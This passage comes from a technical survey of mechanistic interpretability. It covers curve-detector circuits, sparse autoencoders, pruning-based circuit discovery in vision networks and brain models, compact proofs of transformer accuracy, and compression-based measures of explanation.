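The grids of weights also encode spatial arrangement. A right-facing head excites a detector for "head with neck" only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. Where the pathways join, the regions that excite the final neuron extend in opposite directions from its centre, so the snout is at the same point for both kinds of head.

Olah reports that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector from the trained network makes it misclassify animals facing right. The algorithm predicts an error on that side, but we wouldn't expect one from a network that ignored arrangement. This result supports the division into two cases but not the inhibition between them. One could test the inhibition by setting the negative weights between the pathways to zero and checking whether jumbled heads then produce stronger activations.

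Parts of heads also influence the later neurons through more direct routes that bypass both pathways, and the equations leave these routes out. If many right-facing animals still got the right label after the edit, these routes could be one reason, so it would be useful to know what share of the correct labels remain.

Writing this circuit by hand would be harder than writing the curve detectors. Its left-right structure takes three short equations, but l and r depend on detectors for snouts, eyes and fur, and one can't derive a snout's appearance from geometry as one can a curve's. Much of the work would be specifying the kind of factual knowledge that Lillicrap and Kording illustrate with balloons. Olah estimated in his slides that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers, so success in those layers doesn't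 automatically carry over to the rest of the network.

### Curve detectors that single neurons did not reveal

The original explanation covered ten neurons and left gaps between their orientations. The algorithm treats all orientations alike, so it doesn't explain the gaps. The researchers noticed that InceptionV1 also has "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, and suggested that these partly explain the gaps.

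Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that no single neuron represents. The autoencoder for the fifth layer had eight times as many features as the studied part of that layer had neurons. Gorton trained it on activations from many positions in ImageNet images, oversampling large activations because most positions, such as plain backgrounds, produce only small ones.

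Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to curves in orientations that had no dedicated neuron. Gorton tested the features with the same sort of drawings that Cammarata and colleagues had used, so the two sets of detectors can be compared directly.

One double-curve neuron split mainly into three features: a curve in one direction, a curve in the other, and another double curve. Gorton suspected that the third was an autoencoder error. Training two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features made the double-curve feature weaker and the two single-curve features stronger. One would expect this result if the neuron holds two separate curve features, but a stronger penalty also pushes any autoencoder towards different solutions.

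The new features show that the original circuit was incomplete, because some curve features are combinations of neurons that the researchers had set aside. They also support the algorithm, since a procedure that works the same way at every orientation should have detectors in the gaps, which is where the new features were found. Gorton identified these features by what activates them and did not trace the weights that lead to them, so it remains to be checked whether the network builds them by the same rule.

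Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic survey. The fifth layer has several parallel branches, which use grids of different sizes, and the first autoencoder covered only the branch with 5-by-5 grids, where the known curve detectors are. The assumption behind that choice turned out to be partly wrong, because a later autoencoder covered all the branches and found no feature confined to that one. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positively weighted neurons there. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so the original researchers had looked in the right place, but a complete circuit would have to include neurons in other branches.

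*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) goes further and argues that both the single neurons and the autoencoder's features split something continuous into pieces. Its method groups several directions in activation space into a block and treats the block as one feature. One block stays active for curves of every orientation. As a curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's contribution moves around a closed loop, and the position on the loop gives the orientation.

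The paper then splits this loop into components that repeat once, twice or more often per full turn. It finds that certain curve neurons, whose responses repeat every 180 degrees, pick up the component that repeats twice. This fits well with the inhibition between opposite orientations, because a component that repeats every 180 degrees is the same for a curve and its opposite, so subtracting one from the other with equal weights cancels it.

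This mainly changes the mapping in the explanation. In the table above, a family of neurons together held one value, but a block supplies that value directly as an angle. The algorithm's four steps can stay the same, except that θ is now a continuous variable instead of one of ten choices.

### Starting from the algorithm

The curve researchers began with trained weights and looked for an algorithm in them. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) instead begin with a network whose weights carry out a known algorithm, then train it while limiting how far the weights can move.

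Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interpretation. Some network designs imitate an algorithm, with each layer corresponding to one of its steps, but that interpretation applies equally to every possible setting of the weights. Ordinary training may then move the weights to values with no clear relation to the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues want what they call a specific interpretation, which is an interpretation of the particular weights a network ends up with.

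They work with textures, which are images of materials such as gravel or cloth where a similar local pattern appears everywhere without repeating exactly. They model a texture as the product of a random process whose statistics are the same at every position. They also assume that the process is ergodic, meaning that averages over one large enough image nearly match averages over all the images the process could produce. A network can therefore recognise the process from a single such image by estimating the right averages.

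The algorithm that estimates them is the scattering transform:

1. Convolve the image with wavelets, which are small wave patterns of various sizes and angles.
2. Take the magnitude of each response, which discards the exact position of the peaks and troughs.
3. Repeat both steps on the results, using larger wavelets.
4. Average over a wide area.

With two rounds of wavelets, a typical output is

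S(x) = | |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂ | ∗ φ

where x is the image, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are wavelets, φ is the averaging filter and ∗ is convolution. All the wavelets are rotated and resized copies of one pattern, so a short rule gives every weight, as the template G does approximately for the curve detectors. To see whether these averages capture what a texture looks like, the researchers generated new images with the same averages as a given texture. The new images kept its recognisable appearance.

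A linear layer turns the averages into a label. During training, the wavelets can change and the network can begin to combine colour channels, which the original transform processes separately. If Θ₀ is the list of starting weights and Θ the list of current ones, the training objective includes the penalty

λ · ‖Θ − Θ₀‖²

so a larger λ keeps the network closer to the algorithm. The researchers tried values of 0, 0.1 and 1.

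Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on new images and its error on the training images (for which they count near misses as errors). If no weight list is further than R from Θ₀ and there are M training images, the bound grows in proportion to R/√M. Halving R therefore gives about the same guarantee with a quarter of the images. The proof requires that small changes to the weights change the outputs only slightly, and they show that the scattering network meets this condition. They use the bound to justify staying close to the algorithm, not to estimate the actual error.

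In experiments on four image collections, the fine-tuned network beat three alternatives when there was very little training data: the same design with random starting weights, the scattering transform without fine-tuning, and another trainable network that keeps its wavelets fixed. With more data, the fine-tuned network was the best or competitive on three collections. On the fourth, MINC-2500, the network with fixed wavelets overtook it. MINC-2500 consists of images of materials in everyday scenes and is the least texture-like of the four.

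Networks that had moved less from their starting weights generally had a smaller generalisation gap, most strongly on MINC-2500. Pulling the weights towards the scattering transform also gave better accuracy than either the usual practice of pulling them towards zero or not restricting them at all. After fine-tuning, the filters still resembled wavelets.

The part of the texture network that the algorithm doesn't explain is Θ − Θ₀, which researchers can calculate exactly. They can't do this for InceptionV1, the network in the curve study, because nobody has starting weights to subtract. But the texture study explains a network made to be explained, so it can't show what algorithm an ordinary network has learned. Zhang and colleagues say that the framework mainly suits classification, and they leave other uses to future work. The final linear layer also has no counterpart in the scattering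 transform, so the explanation is better at covering what the network measures than how it classifies.

The distance between weights also doesn't quite measure how far a network departs from the algorithm. The rescaled pixel network is 1.5 away from the plain one by this measure but runs exactly the same algorithm. The noisy pixel network is only about 0.04 away, but fires on uniform patches, where the algorithm gives zero.

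## How much of a vision network can be removed before a feature or a decision is lost?

The researchers who explained the curve detectors chose which weights to read and left many smaller ones unexplained. If deleting those smaller weights barely changes the network's behavior, an explanation can leave them out. Several groups have therefore used algorithms to choose what to delete and measured how much of the network has to stay.

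### Scoring connections by their effect on one feature

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, look for the smallest part of a convolutional network that still computes one chosen feature. They delete whole kernels, the small grids of weights that each connect one neuron to another, so a diagram of the remaining circuit needs only one line per kernel. If f(x) is the feature's activation for image x in the full network and g(x) is its activation in the pruned one, they want to minimise

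Σ |f(x) − g(x)|

over a set of images, with at most κ kernels left. The remaining kernels must keep their trained weights. Pruning usually includes retraining the network after each round of deletions, but a retrained circuit might do something the original never did.

Nobody can try every combination of kernels, because there are more than 10⁴³ ways to choose even 13 out of 12,864. Hamblin and colleagues give each kernel a saliency score, which estimates how much the feature would change without it, and keep the κ kernels with the highest scores. The estimate uses the gradient, the rate at which the feature changes when one quantity changes slightly.

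A network with four weights is enough to see how this works:

a = ReLU(0.5x), b = ReLU(4x), f = ReLU(3a + 0.01b)

If x = 1, then a = 0.5, b = 4 and f = 1.54. The score of a weight w is |w · ∂f/∂w|, its size multiplied by the gradient:

| Weight | Size | Gradient | Score | f without this weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x to a | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| a to f | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| x to b | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.5 |
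| b to f | 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 | 1.5 |

If we use the scores to choose two weights to keep, we keep 0.5 and 3, and f stays at 1.5. Keeping the two largest weights, 4 and 3, would break both paths and reduce f to zero. The largest weight has little effect on this feature because its contribution must pass through the smallest weight.

Hamblin and colleagues compare three scores of this kind. SNIP averages the score above over all the weights in a kernel. ActGrad multiplies the kernel's output at each position in the image by the gradient there, and averages the absolute values. A weight's gradient adds up effects from different positions, so these effects can cancel in SNIP but not in ActGrad. FORCE applies SNIP in several rounds and deletes some kernels each time, since a kernel's importance may change once others are deleted. For comparison, they also rank kernels by the average size of their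 weights, excluding any kernels that have no path to the feature.

They tested the scores on several networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, and on a second AlexNet whose training pushed whole groups of weights towards zero. In each network they took 60 neurons from the third convolutional layer onwards and kept between 99% and 0.1% of the kernels that could affect each one. They measured the correlation between each neuron's activations before and after pruning over 2,000 images. The three gradient-based scores did about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead in places, and all three did better than weight size.

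In the AlexNet trained to be sparse, all 896 neurons in the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 after half of their kernels were removed. When more kernels were removed, some neurons degraded quickly, while others kept a high correlation with only 0.1% of their kernels left. A single figure for how far a network can shrink would therefore hide most of this variation.

Correlation is also a lenient measure. If a neuron's activations are 2, 4 and 6 and the circuit gives 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect although every value is half what it should be. Doubling the circuit's output would fix this, but without that correction the later layers of the network would receive the wrong values.

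### What people could read in the small circuits

One neuron in AlexNet's third layer depends on 12,864 kernels. Hamblin and colleagues pruned these to a circuit of 13 whose activations were highly correlated with the original neuron's, and drew all of it, from the pixels up, in one diagram. The strongest connections appear to detect a magenta dot to the right of the centre. An image optimised to activate the original neuron had suggested a far more complicated feature. In this case, pruning led to a short, testable description of what the neuron computes. One could test it by moving the dot or changing its colour.

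Hamblin and colleagues also used pruning to study a neuron in the last convolutional layer of the sparse AlexNet that responds to both terriers' faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The faces and cylinders might share some property that people overlook, or the network might detect them separately and combine the results in one neuron. To find out, they scored the kernels once on the terrier images and once on the cylinder images, and pruned the network separately for each set.

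Each circuit preserved the response to its own images even after heavy pruning, but lost the response to the other set after much less pruning. The two circuits used mostly the same kernels in the first layer and diverged after that. Hamblin and colleagues also divided the mixed images into random halves and repeated the procedure. The two resulting circuits overlapped heavily, and each preserved the response to both halves. This control makes a hidden common property unlikely. A second neuron, which responds to monkeys' faces and to writing, gave similar results. The circuits show that the network recognises a terrier or a monkey separately from the other category that the same neuron responds to, but they don't show how.

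The second case study concerns a neuron in the fourth layer that responds to concentric circles. Hamblin and colleagues drew quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and angles, chose one that strongly activated the neuron, and pruned the network to preserve that response. The resulting circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same angle, but no longer to arcs at other angles. A circuit pruned for a different angle behaved the same way, and the two circuits shared less than 10% of their kernels.

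They then replaced the arcs with right-angled corners. Corners inhibited the neuron at every size and angle, and different angles again had largely separate circuits. These results suggest a rough algorithm that adds up evidence for arcs at each angle, whatever their size, and subtracts evidence for corners. The subtraction would stop a square from counting as a circle. Explaining how the circuits detect arcs would require a closer look at the weights, like the one that produced the curve-detector algorithm.

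### Circuits for a thousand categories

Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025), in *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, extended the method from single features to decisions. They extracted a circuit for each of AlexNet's 1,000 output units, one per category, and evaluated it with a new score called circuit substitution accuracy. The median circuit needed 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score.

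Deleting connections often improved the score at first. At its peak, the median circuit scored 188% of the full network's level with 13.3% of the connections. Andrade and colleagues suspect that pathways for different categories inhibit each other in the full network. A circuit for terriers would then score higher alone, because pruning removes the pathways that inhibit it.

A circuit that outscores the full network is a flawed explanation of it, because the two behave differently. Suppose the score counts correct answers and the full network recognises 50 out of 100 pictures of some category. A circuit at 188% would recognise 94, so it would disagree with the network on at least 44. If inhibition between categories is part of how AlexNet decides, a circuit that omits it describes AlexNet less accurately, even though it detects the category better. The same doubt applies to the 5.0% figure,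 because a circuit can reach 85% of the network's score without getting the same pictures right and wrong.

The circuits for different categories shared anywhere from less than 1% to more than 99% of their connections. The study shows which connections each circuit uses, but not what they compute. AlexNet has about 61 million weights, so if a connection means a single weight, 5% of them is still about three million, too many to read an algorithm from without further simplification.

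### Vision transformers without the attention

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. Every layer adds its results to these lists, and the running total is called the residual stream. Attention modules carry information between tokens, while feed-forward modules transform each token separately.

Attention makes circuits very large. A 224 × 224 pixel image contains 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so a single attention step can carry information along 196 × 196 = 38,416 routes. Researchers often trace such routes one by one in language models, but mostly with texts of only a few tokens.

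*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes only the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder at each layer turns the activations into features, and an extra node stands for whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Edges connect features in neighbouring layers. The method averages each feature over all the patches, which makes the circuit far smaller but discards where in the image the feature was active.

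People can understand a circuit of features only if they can tell what the features mean. The researchers annotated 200 features per layer in three transformers, about 6,600 in total. One transformer was trained on labelled pictures, another (CLIP) on pictures with captions, and the third (DINOv2) on pictures alone. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found features easier to interpret than neurons in every layer. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and included detectors for vanishing points and for the narrow space between two objects. Some early features depended on how the image was divided into patches. For example, one corner detector stopped firing if the corner fell across several patches.

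To find the circuit behind a decision, the researchers estimate the importance of the edge from an earlier feature u to a later feature d as

I = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u₀)

Here m is the score of the chosen category minus the average score of all categories, and u₀ is the median value of u over many images. The formula estimates how much m would change through d if u returned to its median. The method starts at the last layer and selects the k features that matter most to m. In the layer before, it selects the k features whose edges to those matter most, and so on back to the first layer.

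They then test how much of m the circuit recovers. If m is 2 with every feature removed, 12 in the full network and 11 with only the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is (11 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 90%. The results below are for 1,500 ImageNet pictures, averaged over circuits of different sizes:

| Circuit | Trained on labels | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
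| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Circuits made of features are more faithful than circuits made of neurons. The figures for selected neurons and selected features both include a correction for noisy gradients. Without it, faithfulness in the transformer trained on labels was 74.2% for features and 26.3% for neurons. The figures are averages over circuit sizes, so they don't measure how faithful the smallest circuits are, which are the ones people can read.

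"Faithfulness" here covers only the category score, so a circuit could score well even if its intermediate steps were wrong. The researchers therefore also deleted the circuit's features in one layer and measured how much its features in later layers weakened. The average drop was 54% to 55%, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. The selected connections are evidently real, but much of what drives the later features seems to lie outside the circuit.

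With three features per layer, the circuit for a picture of a Granny Smith apple is small enough to read. The first six layers mainly represent the colour green. Features for round shapes appear next, then one for round fruit, and finally one that fires only for Granny Smiths. These features supply part of an algorithm: named variables in a sensible order. The steps between them are less clear because the attention and feed-forward modules perform those steps, and the paper acknowledges that its method captures the modules' roles only indirectly.

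### Using a circuit to remove a misleading cue

A circuit can be useful even if nobody knows the full procedure. In the circuit for one picture, the "freight car" feature received input from features for containers, wheels and graffiti. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, and the transformer had learned to treat it as evidence of a freight car.

The researchers studied seven categories known to have misleading cues of this kind. For each, they traced the circuit of a single picture, identified the misleading feature and deleted it. They then tested how well the transformer could distinguish pictures of the real object from pictures containing only the cue. They measured this by the area under the curve, the probability that a random picture of the real object scores higher than a random picture of the cue alone.

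On average this rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell only from 0.849 to 0.848. An existing method that analyses all the training pictures in a category reached 0.917, so deleting one feature per category achieved about four fifths of that method's improvement. This supports the claim that the transformer uses the graffiti feature when it classifies freight cars. The edit doesn't require knowing how the transformer recognises graffiti or how it weighs graffiti against wheels.

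### Compressed models of the visual cortex

Neuroscientists also use image classifiers as models of the brain. They show a film to a person in a scanner, give the same frames to a network, and predict the activity of each voxel (a small volume of brain tissue) as a weighted sum of the network's activations. In *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models*, Kamali, Suratgar and colleagues (2025) used recordings from six people to ask whether compressing AlexNet makes such models easier to interpret.

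One of their methods, structural compression, deletes the least useful convolutional neurons one at a time and stops before accuracy falls by 2%. Another, deep compression, deletes small weights, makes groups of the remaining weights share a value, and retrains the network. Structural compression shrank individual layers by factors of 1.2 to 2. Deep compression reduced AlexNet from 61 million weights to 2.25 million, a factor of 27. (Kamali and colleagues also give a factor of 1.8 for structural compression of all the weights together. This looks wrong, because the method deletes only convolutional neurons, and the convolutional layers hold just 2.3 million of the 61 million weights.)

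Networks compressed by either method predicted brain activity about as well as the full network in most areas, although deep compression lost 3% in an area that specialises in faces. Deep compression reduced the network's storage, and so the length of its description, much more than its computation. The number of arithmetic operations per picture fell from 724 million to 301 million, a factor of only 2.4, because most of the deleted weights were outside the convolutional layers, which do most of the arithmetic.

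When Kamali and colleagues repeated the structural compression with randomly chosen neurons, accuracy fell by 0.5% to 8%, depending on the brain area. Much of AlexNet is evidently redundant for this purpose, so good predictions after pruning are only weak evidence that the remaining neurons are the important ones.

To interpret the models, the researchers looked at which photographs produced the highest predicted response in each voxel. The top photographs for a given voxel resembled each other more in the structurally compressed model than in the full one, by 0.04 to 0.07 on a correlation scale in eight of the nine areas. But the top photographs often differed between the two models. In area V4, which responds to moderately complex shapes, the models shared only 41% of their top 50 photographs, compared with 81% in the face area. Two models can therefore predict brain activity about equally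 well and still differ on which photographs a voxel responds to most. A more consistent set of photographs is easier to summarise, but consistency doesn't make it more accurate, and a list of photographs doesn't describe the procedure that produces the response.

Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, trained small models from the start instead of pruning a large one. They recorded more than 29,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice and found that networks with two convolutional layers were enough to predict over 70% of the variance in the neurons' responses. According to the group's summary, *Towards a simplified model of primary visual cortex*, the first layer needed only 16 filters. The second layer had to be large to model all the neurons together, but a separate small model for each neuron did just as well. Du and colleagues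 used these models to study how a neuron comes to respond the same way to different versions of a stimulus.

### A retina model reduced to two or three cell types

Reducing a model of the retina did lead to algorithms. In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) started with a three-layer convolutional network that most of them had helped develop. It predicted the activity of ganglion cells, the retina's output cells, in salamanders watching natural films. It also reproduced several well-known responses to artificial stimuli absent from its training data. Tanaka and colleagues wanted to know how the network produced four of these responses.

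Its first layer has eight types of unit, each repeated at 36 × 36 positions, which makes 10,368 units. Tanaka and colleagues reduced it in three steps:

1. They raised the stimulus gradually from nothing to full strength and added up how much each unit contributed to the response along the way. These contributions sum exactly to the response.
2. They combined units that receive the same input. A flash that fills the whole screen affects every position equally, so eight contributions remain, one per type. A moving vertical bar leaves 8 × 36 = 288.
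3. They kept only the types with large contributions, and connected them directly to the output.

One of the four responses is latency coding. When the light suddenly dims, a ganglion cell fires a burst, which comes earlier if the drop in light is larger. An OFF cell, which responds to darkening, quickly excites the ganglion cell. An ON cell, which normally signals brightening, inhibits the ganglion cell a little later. A larger drop in light strengthens this delayed inhibition, which cuts off the end of the burst and makes it peak earlier. Neuroscientists had already proposed this mechanism after years of experiments.

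In the omitted stimulus response, a ganglion cell fires a large burst after a series of regular flashes stops, at about the time it would have responded to the next flash. The delay adjusts to the rhythm of the flashes. In the reduced model, an OFF cell produces the small responses to the flashes, and two ON cells produce the final burst. The first ON cell acts early and sums over several recent flashes, so it contributes most when they come in quick succession. The second acts later and is affected only by the last flash. The burst therefore peaks earlier after rapid flashes and later after slower ones, as the first cell's contribution fades.

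Earlier models either reproduced only the start of the burst at the right time or assumed that certain retinal cells adapt to the rhythm, which recordings didn't confirm. The three-cell explanation was a new hypothesis that experimenters can test.

The other two responses involve a moving bar. When the bar suddenly reverses, it triggers a burst after a fixed delay, regardless of where near the cell the reversal happens. One cell type produces the burst. Its response would come later for more distant reversals, but a second type inhibits the late part more strongly as the distance grows, which keeps the delay constant. The retina also compensates for its processing delay by responding ahead of a moving bar. The second cell type inhibits the trailing side of the activity, which moves the peak towards the front.

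These are algorithms in the sense of named variables and steps, and the same few cell types take part in all of them. But Tanaka and colleagues judged each reduction by whether it kept the defining feature of the response, such as a peak that shifts with the rhythm, rather than by a numerical limit on the error. The connections in the reduced models also depend on the stimulus, as they do in the plain pixel network, which computes |x₁ − x₂|. For the input (9, 4), the method gives x₁ a weight of +1 and x₂ a weight of −1, so the contributions are 9 and −4. For (4, 9), the weights are swapped. The contributions add up to the exact output both times, but a list of them omits the rule that sets the signs, which is half of the algorithm.

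This matters most for the reversing bar, where the burst occurs because many of these weights suddenly change sign. The change is caused by the later layers of the full network, which the reduced model leaves out.

### Where a computation happens and what it is

The Granny Smith circuit connects features for green and round to a feature for the apple. Let g and r be the evidence for green and round, each between 0 and 1. The apple feature might be either of these:

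max(0, g + r − 1) or (g + r)/2

Both functions depend on the same two inputs, so they have the same circuit diagram, and both give 1 for a round green apple. For a green leaf, with g = 1 and r = 0, the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.5, because the first requires both properties while the second counts either as partial evidence. Pruning on apples would keep the same two connections in both cases, so we would learn where the computation happens but not which function is being computed.

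Choosing between them requires varying greenness and roundness separately and watching the apple feature. Tanaka and colleagues did the equivalent for the retina by changing the rhythm of the flashes or the size of the dimming and following each cell type's contribution. Hamblin and colleagues used arcs and corners to do the same for the circle detector. In both studies, pruning left few enough parts to follow, but the researchers found the algorithm by seeing how those parts responded as the input changed.

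A short algorithm can describe a large circuit. The curve-detector algorithm has four steps but describes hundreds of neurons, because the same rule applies at every orientation. Pruning would not reveal that rule, since it can only keep or delete each copy of it.

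## Can the compression and the loss be measured?

Treating explanation as lossy compression means weighing an explanation's length against its distortion. Counting the connections left after pruning doesn't give that length. Researchers have tried to measure both length and distortion for proofs about a network, lists of features and the weights themselves. Most of this work uses small transformers rather than vision models.

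### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

Understanding how a network works should reduce the work needed to establish how well it performs. Gross and colleagues apply this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by turning explanations into proofs of a lower bound on a network's accuracy. A shorter proof means more compression, and the loss is the gap between the bound and the true accuracy. Each proof combines a general argument about networks of one design with a calculation on the particular weights. The calculation is by far the longer part, so they measure proof length in arithmetic operations.

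Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward module. The transformers averaged 99.92% accuracy.

The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million possible inputs. It takes about 2⁴⁷ operations (140 trillion) and gives the exact accuracy, but it requires no understanding of the network. An empty proof establishes only that the accuracy is at least zero.

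To find something in between, Gross and colleagues worked out the algorithm. The attention head scores the four numbers, converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1, and copies each number to the output in proportion to its share. The score rises by about 1.24 when the number rises by 1, and the shares grow exponentially with the scores, so a number gets about e^1.24 ≈ 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. If the input is 3, 10, 20 and 21, then 21 gets about 77% of the attention and 20 gets nearly all the rest. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The last number also has a route to the output that bypasses the head, but this route contributes almost nothing.

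A much shorter proof uses only the division of the network into attention scores, copying and the direct route. Because attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of smaller numbers can't interfere with the answer more than the worst of them would alone. The proof can therefore show that the network is right on (5, 12, 30, 8) by checking only sequences made up of the largest number (30), the last number (8) and at most one of the others. The number of combinations falls from 64⁴ to roughly 64³, and the calculation becomes about four million times shorter. The guaranteed accuracy drops to 95.3%, because for some inputs that the network gets right, the proof checks a harder sequence that the network gets wrong.

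Even shorter proofs rely on the algorithm. Since the attention score depends almost entirely on a number's size, one can treat all numbers well below the largest as a single case and check only the worst of them. The table gives average results for several proofs. The last column gives the number of free parameters one would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour, if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right.

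| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Treat small numbers as one case | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up contributions | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Simplify the attention scores further | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

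The third and fourth proofs are equally long, but one guarantees twice the accuracy of the other. Suppose we want the smallest possible value of f + g, where f = y, g = −y plus a number between 0 and 0.1, and y is either 0 or 10. If we minimise f and g separately, we get 0 and −10, so we can guarantee only that f + g is at least −10, even though y can't be 0 and 10 at once. If we know that g depends mainly on y, we can move the −y from g into f before minimising, and the guarantee rises to 0, the true minimum. Knowing how a quantity varies can therefore reduce the loss without making the proof longer.

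The last two proofs save no operations on networks of this size, partly because Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to check the copying step without multiplying out its matrices. They understood that the head copies numbers, but not how its weights do this.

They also compared networks under the same type of proof, and the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention scores were close to the simplified version. This supports using the guarantee as a measure of faithfulness, at least when the proof length is fixed. The guarantee also covers every possible input, unlike an average over sampled inputs. But it concerns only accuracy on the task, so the proof that tries every input has a perfect score on loss even though it doesn't explain the network's steps. The researchers said the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights into the networks.

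### Why small errors weaken short proofs

The simplified attention scores come from a matrix with one dominant pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next. Ignoring everything else in this matrix causes little error. But the matrix is a product of several matrices, and simplifying each of those before multiplying them would take less computation. This leaves a small error in each matrix. A proof has to hold however these errors combine, so Gross and colleagues had to assume the worst combination. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful.

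More layers would make this worse. In an invented example, suppose each of ten layers adds an error of up to 0.01 and could, in the worst case, double the error it receives. The proof then has to allow for a final error of 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 10.23. If the layers actually pass errors on unchanged and the signs are random, the final error is typically about 0.03. Lowering the bound from 10.23 to 0.03 would require showing why the errors don't compound as they do in the worst case, which would make the proof longer.

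Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why errors stay small in a real network. If so, the pessimists are right about this part of the explanation, even where the main algorithm is as simple as "attend to the largest number and copy it". Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might get around this problem by replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about what typically happens.

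### Counting the bits in a list of features

*Interpretability as Compression* gives an upper estimate of the number of bits needed to send a layer's activations as a sparse autoencoder's list of active features and their amounts:

k × (B + log₂ D)

Here k is the number of active features, D is the size of the dictionary and B is the number of bits used to store each amount. Naming one of D features takes log₂ D bits. The loss is the error in the activations rebuilt from the list, or the increase in the model's prediction error when the rebuilt activations replace the originals.

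One autoencoder for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active for each token (a word or part of a word). Listing the active features takes 14.6 bits to identify each one and 7 bits to record how active it is, so each token takes 65 × (14.6 + 7) ≈ 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits.

Researchers often judge autoencoders by how few active features they need for a given error. At the extreme, this standard favours a lookup table, a dictionary with a separate entry for every state the layer can be in and only one feature active at a time. For texts of 128 tokens, with 50,257 possible tokens at each place, it would need 50,257¹²⁸ entries. Counting bits penalises such a dictionary, because naming an entry takes 128 × log₂ 50,257 ≈ 1,999 bits.

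The paper puts the total for the lookup table at 13,993 bits, apparently the result of multiplying 7 by 1,999 instead of adding them. The paper's formula adds them, which gives 2,006 bits. The ordinary autoencoder still needs fewer bits, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also unfairly favors the autoencoder, which captures only 93% of the variance in the activations while the other two methods lose nothing.

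These totals leave out the dictionary because it has to be sent only once. For the GPT-2 autoencoder, it contains 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. The list saves 3,971 bits per token compared with the raw activations, so the savings exceed the size of the dictionary after about 39,000 tokens, whereas the lookup table would never save enough bits to make up for its own size.

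Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey tested the measure on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders that had the same error but different dictionary sizes, and compared the number of bits each description took. Small dictionaries with many active features learned dots and fragments. Very large dictionaries with few active features learned shapes close to whole digits from the training set. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that could occur in several digits. A person might describe a digit in a similar way, though judging the features by eye is an informal test.

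Counting bits can also show when a feature is worth splitting. Suppose properties A and B each occur half the time, independently. A dictionary with one feature for each property averages one active feature, and the message takes 2 bits. A dictionary with separate features for "A only", "B only" and "both" averages only 0.75 active features, but the message takes 2.43 bits because each of the three features is encoded separately as active or inactive. The split therefore increases sparsity but also lengthens the description. If A and B always occur together, only the "both" feature is ever used, and the message takes just 1 bit with the split dictionary.

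A similar conflict arises with nested categories. Suppose half of all inputs show animals, and half of those show birds. Using a feature for "animal" and sending another bit for "bird" only when that feature is active takes 1.5 bits per input on average. Separate features for "bird" and "other animal" are sparser but take 1.62 bits.

A short message may still be unreadable, so *Interpretability as Compression* adds the condition that people can understand each feature separately. Otherwise, they would have to examine more than 300 million pairs of features in a dictionary of 25,000. The number of bits doesn't measure whether a dictionary meets this condition. Another practical drawback is that the method compares finished autoencoders, so researchers have to train them all first.

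### Splitting the weights into components

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, divide up a network's weights instead of its activations. In the plain pixel network, for example, hidden unit h₁ has weights 1 and −1, and h₂ has weights −1 and 1. We can split the first layer into two components, one with only h₁'s weights and one with only h₂'s, which add up to the original layer. For the input (9, 4), h₂ is zero anyway, so the network needs only the component for h₁, and for (4, 9) it needs only the one for h₂.

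Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, searches for such components with a training objective that has three terms:

- Faithfulness: the components P₁, P₂, …, P_C must add up to the network's weights θ. The penalty is the squared difference between θ and the sum. (This is a narrower sense of "faithfulness" than the one used so far.)
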